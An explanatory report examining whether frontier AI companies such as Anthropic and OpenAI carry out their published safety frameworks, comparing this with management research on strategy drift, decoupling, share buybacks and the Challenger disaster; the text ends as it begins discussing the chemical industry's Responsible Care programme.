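# Do frontier AI companies carry out their safety frameworks as written?

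## What do AI companies' safety frameworks promise?

A frontier safety framework is a public document in which an AI company describes how it will test its most capable models for severe dangers and what it will do if it finds them. The current *Preparedness Framework* (2025) of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defines "severe harm" as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023. OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, covers twelve companies with such a document.

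No law required the early frameworks. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that they have since become a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the European Union. The companies write and interpret their own frameworks and can change them, while competing with one another to release better models.

### Why companies began writing them

METR, then called ARC Evals, developed the idea in 2023. Its *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) was meant to appeal both to people who feared a catastrophe and wanted a moratorium, and to people who thought the fear premature and wanted to keep building. An if-then commitment, which is a promise to take a stated action if a stated condition (the trigger) is met, can suit both groups. The developer names in advance the abilities that its current protections could not handle, tests for them, and stops only if they appear before better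 protections are ready.

METR gave the example of a model that could guide a would-be terrorist through the laboratory work for a biological weapon. Its developer would have to make sure that no user could get that help and that no thief could copy the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and let anyone who holds them run it without restrictions. If the developer could not block the help, it would have to withhold the model even from its own staff. If it could not secure the weights, it would have to stop building models of that kind until it could. METR expected voluntary commitments like these to fall short and wanted regulation to follow, with the frameworks serving as practice.

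Companies gave their own reasons for adopting safety frameworks. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a response to British government policy, Anthropic wrote that it wanted every frontier developer to adopt one, and that the promise to pause was perhaps the most notable part of its own. OpenAI (2023) presented its first framework as one way of meeting the voluntary safety and security commitments it had made that July.

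At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). They pledged to publish a framework, to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, and "in the extreme" not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep the risk below those thresholds. The deadline was the next summit, in France in early 2025, according to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024). A company may change its approach if it publicly explains why, and may withhold information if releasing it would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the public benefit.

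METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index of published frameworks, lists frameworks from ten of the original sixteen companies. Of the other six, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI had published nothing, IBM had summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had written a framework for AI that runs on devices. METR had not added any of the six by December 2025, well past the deadline.

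### One promise, followed through the parts of a framework

Anthropic's promise on biological weapons involves every part of a framework. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the version in force from May 2025 until a rewrite in February 2026, promises roughly that Anthropic will have a stronger set of protections, AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), in place before it releases a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain such weapons and use them.

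The promise exists because Anthropic chose this risk area. Its framework covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons together, and the automation of AI research. Cyberattacks were on a watch list with no fixed threshold. Six of the twelve companies in METR's survey, including Anthropic, cover all three areas. A framework requires no action on a danger outside its chosen areas, however severe the danger becomes. Companies also change which areas they cover. OpenAI tracked persuasion in its 2023 framework and removed it in 2025.

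The next element is the capability threshold, the level of dangerous ability at which the company commits to stronger protections. A model reaches Anthropic's threshold if it can significantly help someone with, for example, an undergraduate science degree. It reaches OpenAI's nearest equivalent, called High, if it can give a novice meaningful help compared with the tools available in 2021. Because that baseline is fixed, a model can't fall below the threshold merely because rival models have become just as helpful. In the version of xAI's framework that METR quotes, a model can be released only if it answers fewer than one in twenty restricted questions on an internal biology and chemistry test. This condition is specific, but it measures how often a model refuses, and a model that refuses may still have the knowledge.

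Anthropic promised to fully assess whether a model had crossed the threshold whenever the model was "notably more capable" than the last one it had fully assessed. A model qualified if it had a fourfold rise in effective compute, which combines the computing power used in training with improvements in algorithms, or six months of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning and other ways of drawing out a model's abilities. The testers were to use versions of the model without its training to refuse, since a skilled attacker might strip that training away. If Anthropic could not show that a model was far enough below the threshold, it would treat the model as if it had crossed it, so doubt alone could make the safeguards due. OpenAI's procedure is looser. Certain scores on automated tests indicate that a model may have crossed a threshold, but an internal Safety Advisory Group then judges all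 the evidence and can ask for deeper studies.

The required safeguards, called ASL-3, covered deployment and security. The deployment safeguards were meant to prevent misuse through layers of filters, monitoring and quick fixes for jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its restrictions). Testers playing the attacker had to show that realistic attackers were highly unlikely to get dangerous help consistently. Anthropic explicitly did not specify how many hours the testers should try or what would count as a pass. The security safeguards were meant to protect the model's weights from criminals, activists and corporate spies, among others, but not from a state that targeted Anthropic in particular. If the safeguards were not ready, Anthropic could use interim measures that gave the same assurance. If it could not do that, it would withdraw the model or, where security was the problem,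 delete the weights. It would also pause the training of any model at least as capable until the security safeguards were in place.

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee whose duties included judgement calls on what the policy meant, decided whether all this had been done. Before acting on a decision to go ahead, they had to share it with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the board, but the policy did not require them to seek approval. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leadership accepts or rejects them, and a committee of the board oversees the process.

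Both companies promised to publish the main results, usually in a system card, the report that comes out with a model. Both kept the right to remove sensitive material, and OpenAI may also remove material to protect intellectual property.

Every framework in METR's survey provides for updates, and companies do make them. Anthropic (2026) lists version 3.4 as its current policy, the ninth since 2023. OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that it expected to update its framework again before any model reached the highest level, Critical. According to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), the company was rewriting the framework in August 2026, as a model called Astra neared that level.

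A company can also set a promise aside without changing its framework, if the framework contains an escape clause. METR suggested one in 2023 for a developer who believed that less careful rivals were about to cause a disaster. To use it, the developer would have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its own scaling was no longer safe. OpenAI's clause lets it lower its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without them. OpenAI must announce the change, judge that it does not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and stay more protective than the rival. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) goes further and separates what the company plans to do alone from what it recommends to the whole industry.

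### Procedural, substantive and stopping promises

Anthropic's biological commitment consists of several promises, which differ in how much they burden the company. A procedural promise commits the company to taking certain steps, such as running the full assessment periodically, writing the report and showing it to the board. A substantive promise commits it to achieving a result, such as having the ASL-3 filters working before release. A stopping promise commits it to halting work, for example pausing training if the weights are not secure.

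Procedural promises take staff time, and outsiders can sometimes tell that a company has missed one because a report is absent. Substantive promises take engineering work and may delay a launch. They also contain words like "sufficiently", so someone has to judge whether they have been met. Keeping a promise to stop could put a company behind its competitors. All twelve companies in METR's survey promise some form of accountability, but only nine state conditions for halting a release and eight for halting development.

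A promise to stop applies only when the model has crossed the threshold and the safeguards are not ready, so most of the time it requires no action. METR argued that such a promise still gives a developer a strong reason to finish its protections early, since the developer cannot keep scaling without them. But the promise also gives the developer a reason to find that the model has not crossed the threshold, or that the existing safeguards are sufficient.

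Some promises to stop development include an unusual condition for resuming it. For a model at the Critical level in biology, OpenAI promised to halt further development until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard, which OpenAI itself writes.

### How a promise can turn out

The fair way to judge a promise is against the version of the framework in force on the day the promise falls due. Suppose a company promises to test its models every six months, and to have a working filter against weapons questions before it releases any model that could help a novice make a pathogen. Each promise has six possible outcomes.

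| Outcome | Meaning | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | The company did what the text required, on time. | A model crosses the threshold in March. The filter works by April, and the release follows in May. |
| Kept late | The company did it after the deadline. | The six-monthly tests finish three weeks late. |
| Reinterpreted | The company read the text so that it did not apply, and left the wording alone. | Ten thousand customers get the model without the filter. The company calls this a "preview", which in its view is no release. |
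| Revised before it fell due | The company changed the text while the trigger still lay ahead. | In February the company changes "novice" to "novice working without internet access". The March model no longer qualifies. |
| Breached | The company failed to do what the text in force plainly required. | The release comes in March and the filter in June. |
| Cannot be determined | The public evidence does not settle the matter. | The company announces that the model fell below the threshold and publishes no results. |

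If a company promised to have a safeguard in place before releasing a model, adding it late is a breach. A late test report still informs people, but a filter added three months after release leaves the model without that protection in the meantime. Changing the text after the due date does not undo a breach. A company breaks no rule by changing it earlier, and the change may be an improvement, but people who relied on the old wording may get less than they were promised.

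Reinterpretation is the hardest to judge. Whether a company has reinterpreted its framework depends on what the words plainly mean, and vaguer words allow more good-faith readings. For example, two biologists with all the test results could disagree about whether a model "significantly" helps a beginner.

### Why outsiders often cannot tell

Outsiders usually do not have the test results. The company runs the tests, judges the safeguards and decides what to publish. Anthropic (2026) keeps a list on its website, first published in October 2024, of ways it fell short of its first policy. One entry is a round of evaluations that finished three days after the required interval, which nobody without the company's test schedule would have noticed. Anthropic deserves credit for checking and disclosing this, but a record built from such disclosures makes companies that report their lapses look worse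 than those that don't.

Often, too, a promise cannot be checked yet because the condition that triggers it has not been met. Since December 2023, OpenAI has had a rule against further development of models at its highest risk level. On 1 September 2026, it announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was the first model it had placed at the Critical level under its current framework, because of the model's hacking ability. By OpenAI's own assessment, no model had triggered the rule in the nearly three years before then, so its conduct in that period is not evidence of whether it would keep the promise.

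A pause shows that a company kept a promise to stop only if the framework in force at the time required the pause. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic stopped the general release of new advanced models at the end of November 2026 so that its safety and security measures could keep up. But Anthropic had clarified in April that it may pause whenever it sees fit, even if its policy doesn't require it, so this pause may have been voluntary.

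## How do written plans turn into different practice?

Management researchers were comparing organisations' plans with their conduct decades before any AI company wrote a safety framework. Henry Mintzberg of McGill University began the best-known line of this work in the early 1970s. In *Patterns in Strategy Formation* (1978), he defined a strategy as "a pattern in a stream of decisions". Most people use the word for a plan made before the decisions, but Mintzberg's definition allowed researchers to also find strategies that nobody had written down.

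### Intended, emergent and realized strategy

Suppose a bakery owner plans to open two more shops and sell bread to hotels. That plan is her intended strategy. Five years later she has the two shops, no hotel has ever placed an order, and half her income comes from wedding cakes, which she began making because customers kept asking for them. The shops are deliberate strategy, since she intended them and they happened. The hotel sales are unrealized strategy. The cakes are emergent strategy, a regular part of the business that nobody planned. The shops and cakes together are her realized strategy, which is what an observer would see.

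Something similar happened at the National Film Board of Canada, a government film producer. In *Crafting Strategy* (1987), Mintzberg told how one of its films ran unexpectedly long, so the board showed it in cinemas. Other film-makers took up the idea, and the board ended up with a strategy of making feature films.

Mintzberg's group traced such patterns by listing an organisation's decisions and actions in date order and looking for periods in which they were consistent. They then used documents and interviews to find out why each pattern had formed or broken. *Tracking Strategies* brings together the studies, which cover six businesses, two government cases, an architectural firm, a university and one of its professors, mostly over three or four decades. Mintzberg saw a struggle between a changing environment and bureaucratic momentum, with leaders mediating between them. Mintzberg (1979)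 concluded that almost all strategies seem to be at least partly emergent.

The strength of these studies is their length, because a two-year study would miss a pattern that takes ten years to form. But there are only eleven of them, and the researchers identified the patterns in hindsight. The studies show how practice can diverge from written plans, but not how often it does.

Mintzberg and Waters (1985), in *Of Strategies, Deliberate and Emergent*, set three conditions for a perfectly deliberate strategy. The organisation must have intentions so precise that nobody could doubt what it wanted before it acted. Virtually everyone in it must share or accept those intentions. And no market, technology or government can interfere while people carry them out. Christensen and Donovan (2008), in *The Processes of Strategy Development and Implementation*, gave managers a version of these conditions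 and judged that all three seldom hold at once. A perfectly emergent strategy is about as unlikely, since people would have to act consistently for years without intending to. Mintzberg and Waters described eight types of strategy between these extremes, listed here roughly from most deliberate to most emergent.

| Type | How the strategy comes about |
|---|---|
| Planned | Leaders state precise intentions and use budgets, schedules and other formal controls to carry them out in a predictable environment. |
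| Entrepreneurial | One leader in personal control follows a vision that he or she has not fully written down and can change. |
| Ideological | Members share a vision and hold one another to it through strong norms. |
| Umbrella | Leaders set boundaries or broad goals, and other people decide what to do within them. |
| Process | Leaders control how people make decisions, for example by choosing the staff and the structure, and leave the content to others. |
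| Unconnected | One part of the organisation follows its own pattern, without central direction or against it. |
| Consensus | People settle into a common pattern by adjusting to one another, though no leader intended it. |
| Imposed | An outside force, such as a government, dictates the pattern or removes the alternatives. |

Parts of a frontier safety framework are closer to an umbrella or process strategy than to the planned strategy the document resembles. Anthropic left the pass mark for its safeguard tests open, and OpenAI left the weighing of evidence to its advisory group. In such cases, people inside the company decide much of the content later, and a reader can't tell from the document what they will decide.

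### How Intel left the memory business

Robert Burgelman, a Stanford professor, spent twelve years studying the chip-maker Intel from the inside. In *Strategy Is Destiny*, he distinguished official strategy, which is what top managers say the company is trying to do, from strategic action, which is what the company does. The two differed greatly at Intel in the early 1980s.

Gordon Moore and Robert Noyce founded Intel in 1968 to make memory chips, and in 1970 the company introduced dynamic random-access memory (DRAM). Intel's sales grew from $4.2 million that year to more than $850 million in 1980 (Lécuyer, 2019, *Confronting the Japanese Challenge*). At their height, DRAMs brought in 90% of Intel's revenue, and the company held 83% of the market (Shepherd, *Strategy development at Intel*). In 1971, an Intel engineer working on an order for a Japanese calculator company invented the microprocessor,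 which puts a computer's central processing unit on one chip. Its sales grew through the rest of the decade, for various small uses.

Both products needed capacity in the same factories, which made chips on silicon discs called wafers. Christensen and Donovan describe how Intel allocated that capacity. Production schedulers met once a month. The sales department gave them a forecast for each product, and the accountants ranked the products by gross margin per wafer. The schedulers gave the top product all the capacity it needed to meet its forecast, then did the same for each product down the list. The last product got whatever was left.

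Suppose a factory can process 1,000 wafers in a month. Microprocessors get first priority and need 500, and another kind of memory chip needs 300. DRAMs get the remaining 200, even if customers would have bought three times as many. If microprocessors need 600 the next month, DRAMs get 100.

According to Shepherd, Intel's first finance director had created the rule to keep the company at the leading edge of technology. The rule suited Intel's business, which was to bring out complex chips before anyone else could make them, charge high prices, and move on once rivals had copied them. It favoured DRAMs while they were new and profitable.

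Then Japanese companies learned to make memory chips more cheaply. In 1986, about 75% of the chips from Japanese production lines worked, 15 percentage points more than the American average for similar chips, according to Lécuyer. As Japanese firms cut their prices, DRAMs fell to the bottom of Intel's monthly list, and the schedulers gave more and more factory capacity to microprocessors. Senior managers had not decided to leave the memory business. Christensen and Donovan report that they were still putting two-thirds of research and development spending into DRAMs, because they believed Intel had to stay good at making them to make anything else well.

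The managers of Intel's DRAM business saw what was happening. They asked for factory capacity of their own and proposed allocating capacity by manufacturing cost instead of margin. Senior management refused, choosing to keep a rule that was taking capacity away from the product they officially favoured.

Over ten years, Intel's share of the market for DRAMs, a type of memory chip, fell from 83% to 1.3%, and DRAMs shrank to 5% of its revenue. Many top managers still thought of Intel as a DRAM company when its share was 2 or 3%, according to Stanford GSB (1996). Top managers didn't decide to leave the DRAM business until 1985. The following year, Intel lost $173 million and nearly a third of its workforce. By 1992 it was the largest semiconductor manufacturer in the world.

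Cheaper Japanese chips would have hurt Intel's DRAM business under any rule. Lécuyer points out that many histories of Intel neglect manufacturing, where its costs were far above those of its Japanese rivals. But because of the monthly ranking, Intel changed its production in response to falling prices before top managers had accepted that the business was lost. Part of Burgelman's account rests on memory, since he only began working in 1989 with Andy Grove, one of the executives who decided to leave the business. *Revisiting the Theory of Intra-Organizational Ecology and Organizational Change* notes that Burgelman himself acknowledged Intel may just have been lucky, partly because its factories could at first switch fairly easily from one chip to another.

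A reader of Intel's statements in 1984 would have thought it was a memory company, but its production schedule showed otherwise. The closest equivalent to that schedule at an AI company is how it divides staff, computing power and time between safety work and the next launch. Companies seldom publish this in detail.

### Other ways that practice leaves the text

Intel's monthly meeting was an unusually formal way to allocate resources. Christensen and Donovan argue that people at every level allocate resources all day long, as when an engineer on several projects picks one to work on this morning. They describe the European arm of a consulting firm that set two goals in 1996, to serve only the world's thousand largest companies and to lead the market in e-commerce advice. By 1999 it had met the first goal but had no e-commerce projects. Its revenue came from those large clients, which were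 slow to take up e-commerce, so the second goal could fail without anyone at the firm opposing it.

Vague wording lets practice diverge from a written plan even when there is plenty of money and staff, because the people who apply the plan have to decide what it means. The sociologist Lauren Edelman's *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* (1992) drew on a survey of 346 organisations to study how American employers responded to the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which banned discrimination at work without clearly defining it. Edelman argued that employers created visible signs of compliance, such as equal-opportunity offices and written anti-discrimination rules, and that these came to shape what compliance meant. An employer could set up such an office with or without reducing discrimination. The survey is better evidence of who decided what the law meant in practice than of what happened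 to job applicants.

A precise target creates a different problem, because people may pursue the number and forget what it was meant to measure. Peter Blau's *The Dynamics of Bureaucracy* (1955) describes an American state employment agency that judged its staff by how many interviews they held with job-seekers. Staff held more interviews and put less effort into finding people jobs. English ambulance services later had to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood's *What's Measured Is What Matters* (2006) reported that recorded times at some services bunched suspiciously just below eight minutes, and that some services had altered their figures. Similarly, a company that promises a low score on a fixed list of dangerous questions, as xAI did, could improve the score without making its model much safer.

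Practical drift can happen even when a plan is clearly worded and has a good target. Scott Snook, a US Army officer and organisational scholar, introduced the idea in *Friendly Fire* (2000) to explain an accident over northern Iraq. On 14 April 1994, two American fighter jets shot down two American helicopters, killing all 26 people aboard. The written orders required fighters to search the no-fly zone before any other aircraft entered it, but helicopter crews had their own work there and had got used to going in early. They also used a different radio frequency and identification code from those the fighter pilots expected inside the zone.

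In Snook's explanation of the accident, planners write rules for the worst case, in which every unit must coordinate closely with every other. Ordinary days don't require that, so each unit drops the parts that get in its way, and nothing bad happens. This went on for nearly three years in Iraq. Then one day the units did need to coordinate, and each acted as if the others were still following the written rules. Each shortcut was fairly harmless as long as nobody else relied on the step it skipped. An AI company's security staff could make a similar mistake if they relied on a test without knowing that the testing team had shortened it.

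At NASA, people mostly followed the procedures. The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven, after rubber seals failed in a joint of one of its booster rockets. Engineers had first found that hot gas had damaged such a seal in 1981, though the design allowed for no damage. They analysed the problem, concluded that the safety margin was large enough, and recorded the risk as acceptable. Later flights brought more damage, more analyses and more safe returns, and engineers and managers came to expect damage that had once alarmed them. Diane Vaughan's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) calls this the normalization of deviance. The night before the launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters advised against flying in such cold weather. NASA managers challenged their data, and the company's managers overruled the engineers.

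Vaughan concluded from NASA's records and from interviews that managers had largely followed the rules, although Vaughan had expected to find them breaking rules to stay on schedule. The reviews took place and the right people signed the forms. An AI company could therefore keep every procedural promise in its safety framework, running every test and writing every report, and still accept a little more risk each time.

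In *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society*, Rasmussen (1997) offers an explanation for why such changes so often make work more dangerous. In his model, people can vary how they work within three boundaries, set by what the organisation can afford, how much work people can bear, and what is safe. Managers press people to save money and people try to save themselves effort, and both pressures push work towards the safety boundary. People can see a budget overrun in the accounts and feel their own exhaustion, but they may not notice the safety boundary until they have crossed it.

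One of Rasmussen's cases was the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which left Zeebrugge in 1987 with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. Those responsible for the ship's design, the harbour, the loading and the timetable had each made choices that seemed reasonable in their own area, but none could see how the choices would combine. Rasmussen also held that nobody follows rules to the letter, so an investigator can nearly always find a broken rule after an accident.

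That warning applies to all of this research. Rasmussen, Snook and Vaughan worked backwards from disasters. Other organisations may have cut the same corners without an accident, or faced the same pressures and kept to their rules, but this approach leaves them out. The accident studies are good evidence that drift happens and of how it works, but they provide little evidence of how likely it is in a given company.

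### When leaving the plan is learning

Mintzberg thought that departing from a plan was often sensible, and Honda's arrival in America became the standard example. In Christensen and Donovan's account, Honda's sales of the Supercub, a small motorcycle for crowded Japanese cities, had reached 300,000 by 1959. Honda had found from its research that Americans rode long distances, so it built a larger machine for them, aimed for a tenth of the market and sent three employees to Los Angeles. The clutches failed and the engines leaked oil, and warranty repairs nearly bankrupted the company. The three men had brought Supercubs for getting around town, and one of them began racing his in the hills to relieve his frustration. People who saw it wanted one. The team turned away a buyer from the Sears catalogue because small bikes were not part of the strategy. After nearly three years of failure with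 the large machines, they changed their minds and set about persuading headquarters. By 1964 most of the new strategy was in place, and it made Honda the leading motorcycle brand in America.

Honda's research was right about how Americans rode but missed what they would buy, which the company could hardly have discovered without selling something. Drawing on cases like this one, Mintzberg argued in *Rethinking Strategic Planning Part II* that no formal technique can create a strategy. In his view, planners can work out the consequences of an existing strategy, so "strategic programming" would be a better name for what they do.

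This was an attack on the planning school, whose leading figure was Igor Ansoff. Ansoff published an influential book on corporate strategy in 1965, and by the mid-1970s his school dominated the field in volume of publication, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Reflecting on the Strategy Process*. It faltered in the 1980s. In 1991 Ansoff replied in the *Strategic Management Journal* that Mintzberg had gone from describing how some organisations behave to prescribing how organisations in general should behave. Ansoff argued that trial and error could serve a firm whose surroundings changed slowly, but that a firm whose surroundings changed faster than it could experiment had to think ahead or respond too late. His own earlier research had also found that American firms that planned their acquisitions did better on average than firms that didn't. Mintzberg answered in the same journal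 that year with *Learning 1, Planning 0*, which asked how anyone could know that a new strategy would work before trying it.

Ansoff's argument is stronger for the gravest dangers in a safety framework. Honda could survive leaking engines and learn from them, but nobody would want an AI company to release a model to find out whether it helps people make a pathogen. METR proposed if-then commitments so that companies would decide in advance what to do. Mintzberg's argument is stronger for the methods in a framework. Companies had little experience of testing for dangerous abilities in 2023, and a company that finds one of its tests uninformative ought to replace it, even if its policy names the old one.

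### Where a safety commitment is unlike a strategy

Strategy in its narrow sense, Burgelman writes, means planning how to use resources to reach objectives and "prevail in competition". By that standard Intel's departure from its official strategy was a success, since the schedulers moved its factories out of a business it was losing and into one it went on to win. A promise not to release a model until its safeguards work has the opposite purpose. It is meant to hold even when the safeguards aren't ready, a rival has just launched, and keeping the promise will cost the company money. A company that let effort shift to the most profitable product, as Intel did, would abandon the promise exactly when it was needed. Mintzberg's sympathy for emergent strategy therefore doesn't justify missing a commitment to stop.

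Other people also rely on a safety commitment, whereas Honda had no obligation to anyone to sell a large motorcycle. A company that publishes a framework tells governments, customers and its own staff what to expect, and they may act on it. A government might delay a law, for example.

AI companies also get worse feedback than Intel did. Intel's accountants ranked its products every month, so anyone who looked could easily see when one was failing. An AI company that weakens a safeguard may see no bad result for years, either because the safeguard was unnecessary or because nobody has yet tried to misuse the model. At NASA, each safe landing made the damaged seals look more acceptable, and uneventful releases could mislead an AI company in the same way.

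AI companies also rewrite their frameworks often, and they can change the text to match what they already do. In Snook's account, by contrast, the orders stayed much the same while practice drifted away from them, and Intel's leaders kept their official strategy for years after production had begun to shift. If an AI company revises its framework to fit its practice, the two might match even though both have moved a long way from the original promise. To detect this, one has to compare each version of the framework with the one before it, as well as with the company's conduct.

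## How often are written plans and pledges kept, and what predicts it?

Cases like Intel and *Challenger* show how organisations come to depart from their plans, but not how often. Researchers have estimated that by checking what became of large numbers of plans and pledges, including management decisions, share buybacks, pollution codes and climate targets. None of these is quite like a promise to hold back an AI model, but they give some idea of how often organisations do what they planned or pledged.

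### Decisions that managers made and then dropped

Paul Nutt of Ohio State University spent two decades collecting ordinary decisions by senior managers in the United States and Canada, such as buying a hospital scanner, changing a bonus policy or ending a bank's Saturday opening. *Surprising but true* (Nutt, 1999) reports on 356 of them. For each one, Nutt interviewed the manager in charge and a colleague separately, compared their accounts with documents, and dropped the case if the two could not agree on what had happened. When he checked again two years after the organisation first put each decision into practice, 62% had lasted and 50% were still in full use.

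Nutt counted a decision as a success if the organisation used it, whether or not it did any good. A merger succeeded if the companies completed it. His figures are close to what matters for a safety framework, which is whether a company does what it decided to do. But he also counted dropping a bad idea as a failure. One air-conditioning firm spent eight years trying to build a part for a solar heat pump before giving up, which Nutt counted as a failure even though giving up sooner would have saved the firm money.

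The 50% failure rate also depends on which decisions executives chose to show Nutt, and most people would rather talk about a success. In his book *Why Decisions Fail*, he suggests that the true rate may be higher, because managers tend to cover up failures that outsiders haven't noticed.

The share of decisions in full use two years later varied widely with how managers had introduced them. It was 35% when managers simply issued an order, 47% when they relied on experts' arguments to persuade people, and 73% when they put some of the people affected on a task force. It was 92% in the 26 cases where managers showed their colleagues that comparable organisations were performing better and then stayed in charge of the change themselves. Nutt attributes these differences to the tactics. Managers may also have resorted to orders when they expected trouble, which could explain part of the gap,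 although he reports that the last of the four approaches worked best however much resistance there was at the start.

Many management books give a gloomier figure, that 50 to 90% of strategies fail. In *Strategy implementation*, Cândido and Santos (2015) looked for the source of such figures and found estimates from 7% to about 90%, several based on very little evidence. In 1999, for example, Ram Charan and Geoffrey Colvin used their consulting experience and 38 telephone interviews to estimate that poor execution causes 70% of strategy failures. Robert Kaplan and David Norton later cited this as if 70% of all strategies failed. Another popular figure, an 80% failure rate for quality programmes, came from a consultancy's survey. Cândido and Santos asked the consultancy and the people who had quoted the survey for a copy, but never got one. They point out that consultancies, which produced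 most of the highest estimates, can use them to sell their services.

Better surveys would still not produce a single rate, because the rate depends on what counts as success. One of the studies Cândido and Santos reviewed, by Christopher Voss, followed 14 companies that installed new manufacturing technology. All 14 got it working, but only two became more competitive as a result. An AI company could likewise install the filter its framework requires and find that determined attackers get past it.

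A smaller British study, *Planned or Prioritized?* (Hickson, Miller and Wilson, 2003), examined 55 decisions and found two approaches associated with success. In one, managers could draw on experience of similar work. In the other, the organisation's culture and structure already suited the change. Decisions that combined the two did best, and those with neither generally did worse. *Beyond planning* (Miller, Wilson and Hickson, 2004) added that strength in one approach could be enough, but that careful planning alone did not guarantee success. This is a problem for a new kind of policy like a frontier safety framework, since no company in 2023 had experience of carrying one out.

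### Decoupling

Most of the managers in these studies presumably wanted their decisions to work, but an organisation may also adopt a policy mainly because outsiders expect it to have one. John Meyer and Brian Rowan described this in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), an essay that grew out of their research on schools. Schools adopted standards and procedures that satisfied governments and local communities, while teachers went on teaching much as before. Meyer and Rowan used the term decoupling for adopting a formal policy that leaves daily practice largely unaffected. Decoupling lets an organisation win outside approval while staying free to run its own work. Unlike practical drift, which takes time, it can begin as soon as the organisation adopts the policy.

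Decoupling can happen without anyone lying. The people who write a policy may sincerely support it but have no control over the people whose work it covers. Or two outside groups may make incompatible demands of an organisation, which then puts both in writing and carries out only one.

Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell, in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (2012), distinguished policy-practice decoupling, in which an organisation does not carry out its policy, from means-ends decoupling, in which it carries out the policy faithfully but the policy does little for its stated purpose. A school that never holds the inspections it promised is an example of the first kind, while one that holds every inspection but teaches its pupils no better is an example of the second. Bromley and Powell argued that means-ends decoupling was becoming more common because outsiders were checking more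 closely whether organisations followed their policies. Organisations therefore followed them, and staff spent more time on work whose value nobody had shown.

An AI company that skipped a promised test for biological weapons risk would be decoupling policy from practice. If it ran the test every time but the test could not detect the danger, it would be decoupling means from ends. Only skipping the test breaks the promise, so a count of kept promises could make a company that runs an ineffective test look safe.

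### Share buybacks that companies announced but did not carry out

Early research on decoupling consisted mostly of case studies, because it is hard to observe what hundreds of organisations do. Share buybacks made larger studies possible, because a company announces how many of its shares it may buy back and researchers can count how many it then buys.

Investors usually welcome the announcement of a share buyback, because it suggests that managers think the shares are worth having and promises to pay out cash that they might otherwise spend on unwise takeovers or perks. But a plan typically names a number of shares and no date, and nothing obliges the company to finish. Buyback plans became fashionable in the late 1980s, when shareholders were pressing American managers to show that they were accountable. Westphal and Zajac's *Decoupling Policy from Practice* (2001) followed 412 large and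 medium-sized companies. These companies adopted 544 plans between September 1986 and December 1990, compared with 148 in the five years before.

Westphal and Zajac found that in a year when a plan was open, companies bought on average 9% of the shares it allowed them to buy that year. Over a longer period, companies had bought an average of about 43% of the shares under their earlier plans. Clifford Stephens and Michael Weisbach found more follow-through in *Actual Share Reacquisitions in Open-Market Repurchase Programs* (1998), estimating from 450 programmes in the 1980s that companies bought 74 to 82% of the announced shares within three years. Because these estimates are so far apart, the studies are better evidence that some companies don't carry out their plans than of how many don't.

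Westphal and Zajac mainly wanted to know which companies failed to follow through on buybacks. They expected these failures where the chief executive had power over the board, because a buyback uses up cash that managers would like to control. Their index of this power combined how long the chief executive had served compared with the directors, how many directors had joined after the chief executive, whether the chief executive also chaired the board, and how many shares the directors owned.

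Companies with more powerful chief executives bought less, but the difference was small. The model predicts that a company whose chief executive is well above average in power (by one standard deviation) would buy about 0.4 percentage points less of the available shares each year, against the average of 9%. Connections to other companies had larger effects. If a company shares directors with several others that have announced buybacks, the model predicts that it would buy 2 percentage points less a year if those others had bought none of their available shares than if they had bought all of them. This association was about 60% stronger where the chief executive was well above average in power.

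Companies that didn't carry out one policy also seemed less likely to carry out another. Many had earlier adopted plans to tie executives' pay to long-term results, but 54% of those plans never led to a grant of any shares. Companies that had left such a pay plan unused later bought fewer shares under their buyback plans. Westphal and Zajac think that directors and executives learn, from their own company or from one where they sit on the board, that a policy can win approval without anyone carrying it out.

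Companies had reason to learn this, since investors did little to punish them for failing to follow through. Earlier work by Westphal and Zajac had found that share prices rose after companies adopted policies of this kind, even when the companies did not carry them out. In some of their models, companies with more of their shares held by pension funds and other big institutions bought back less stock. Westphal and Zajac suggest that these investors wanted formal signs of good management and were fairly easily satisfied by them.

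These findings are all correlations. The models control for cash flow, debt, size and share performance, among other things, but a company can stop buying back shares for good reasons that no model includes, such as a lawsuit or a price war. Konan Chan and colleagues studied more than 7,600 programmes announced between 1980 and 2000 and found that companies in financial distress were less likely to follow through, according to the University of Illinois News Bureau.

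### A safety code without penalties

The chemical industry is a closer comparison to AI companies, because its companies also promised to limit harm to other people. In 1984, a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990, and most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another. In October 1989, the Chemical Manufacturers Association launched Responsible Care, a programme that every member had to adopt.

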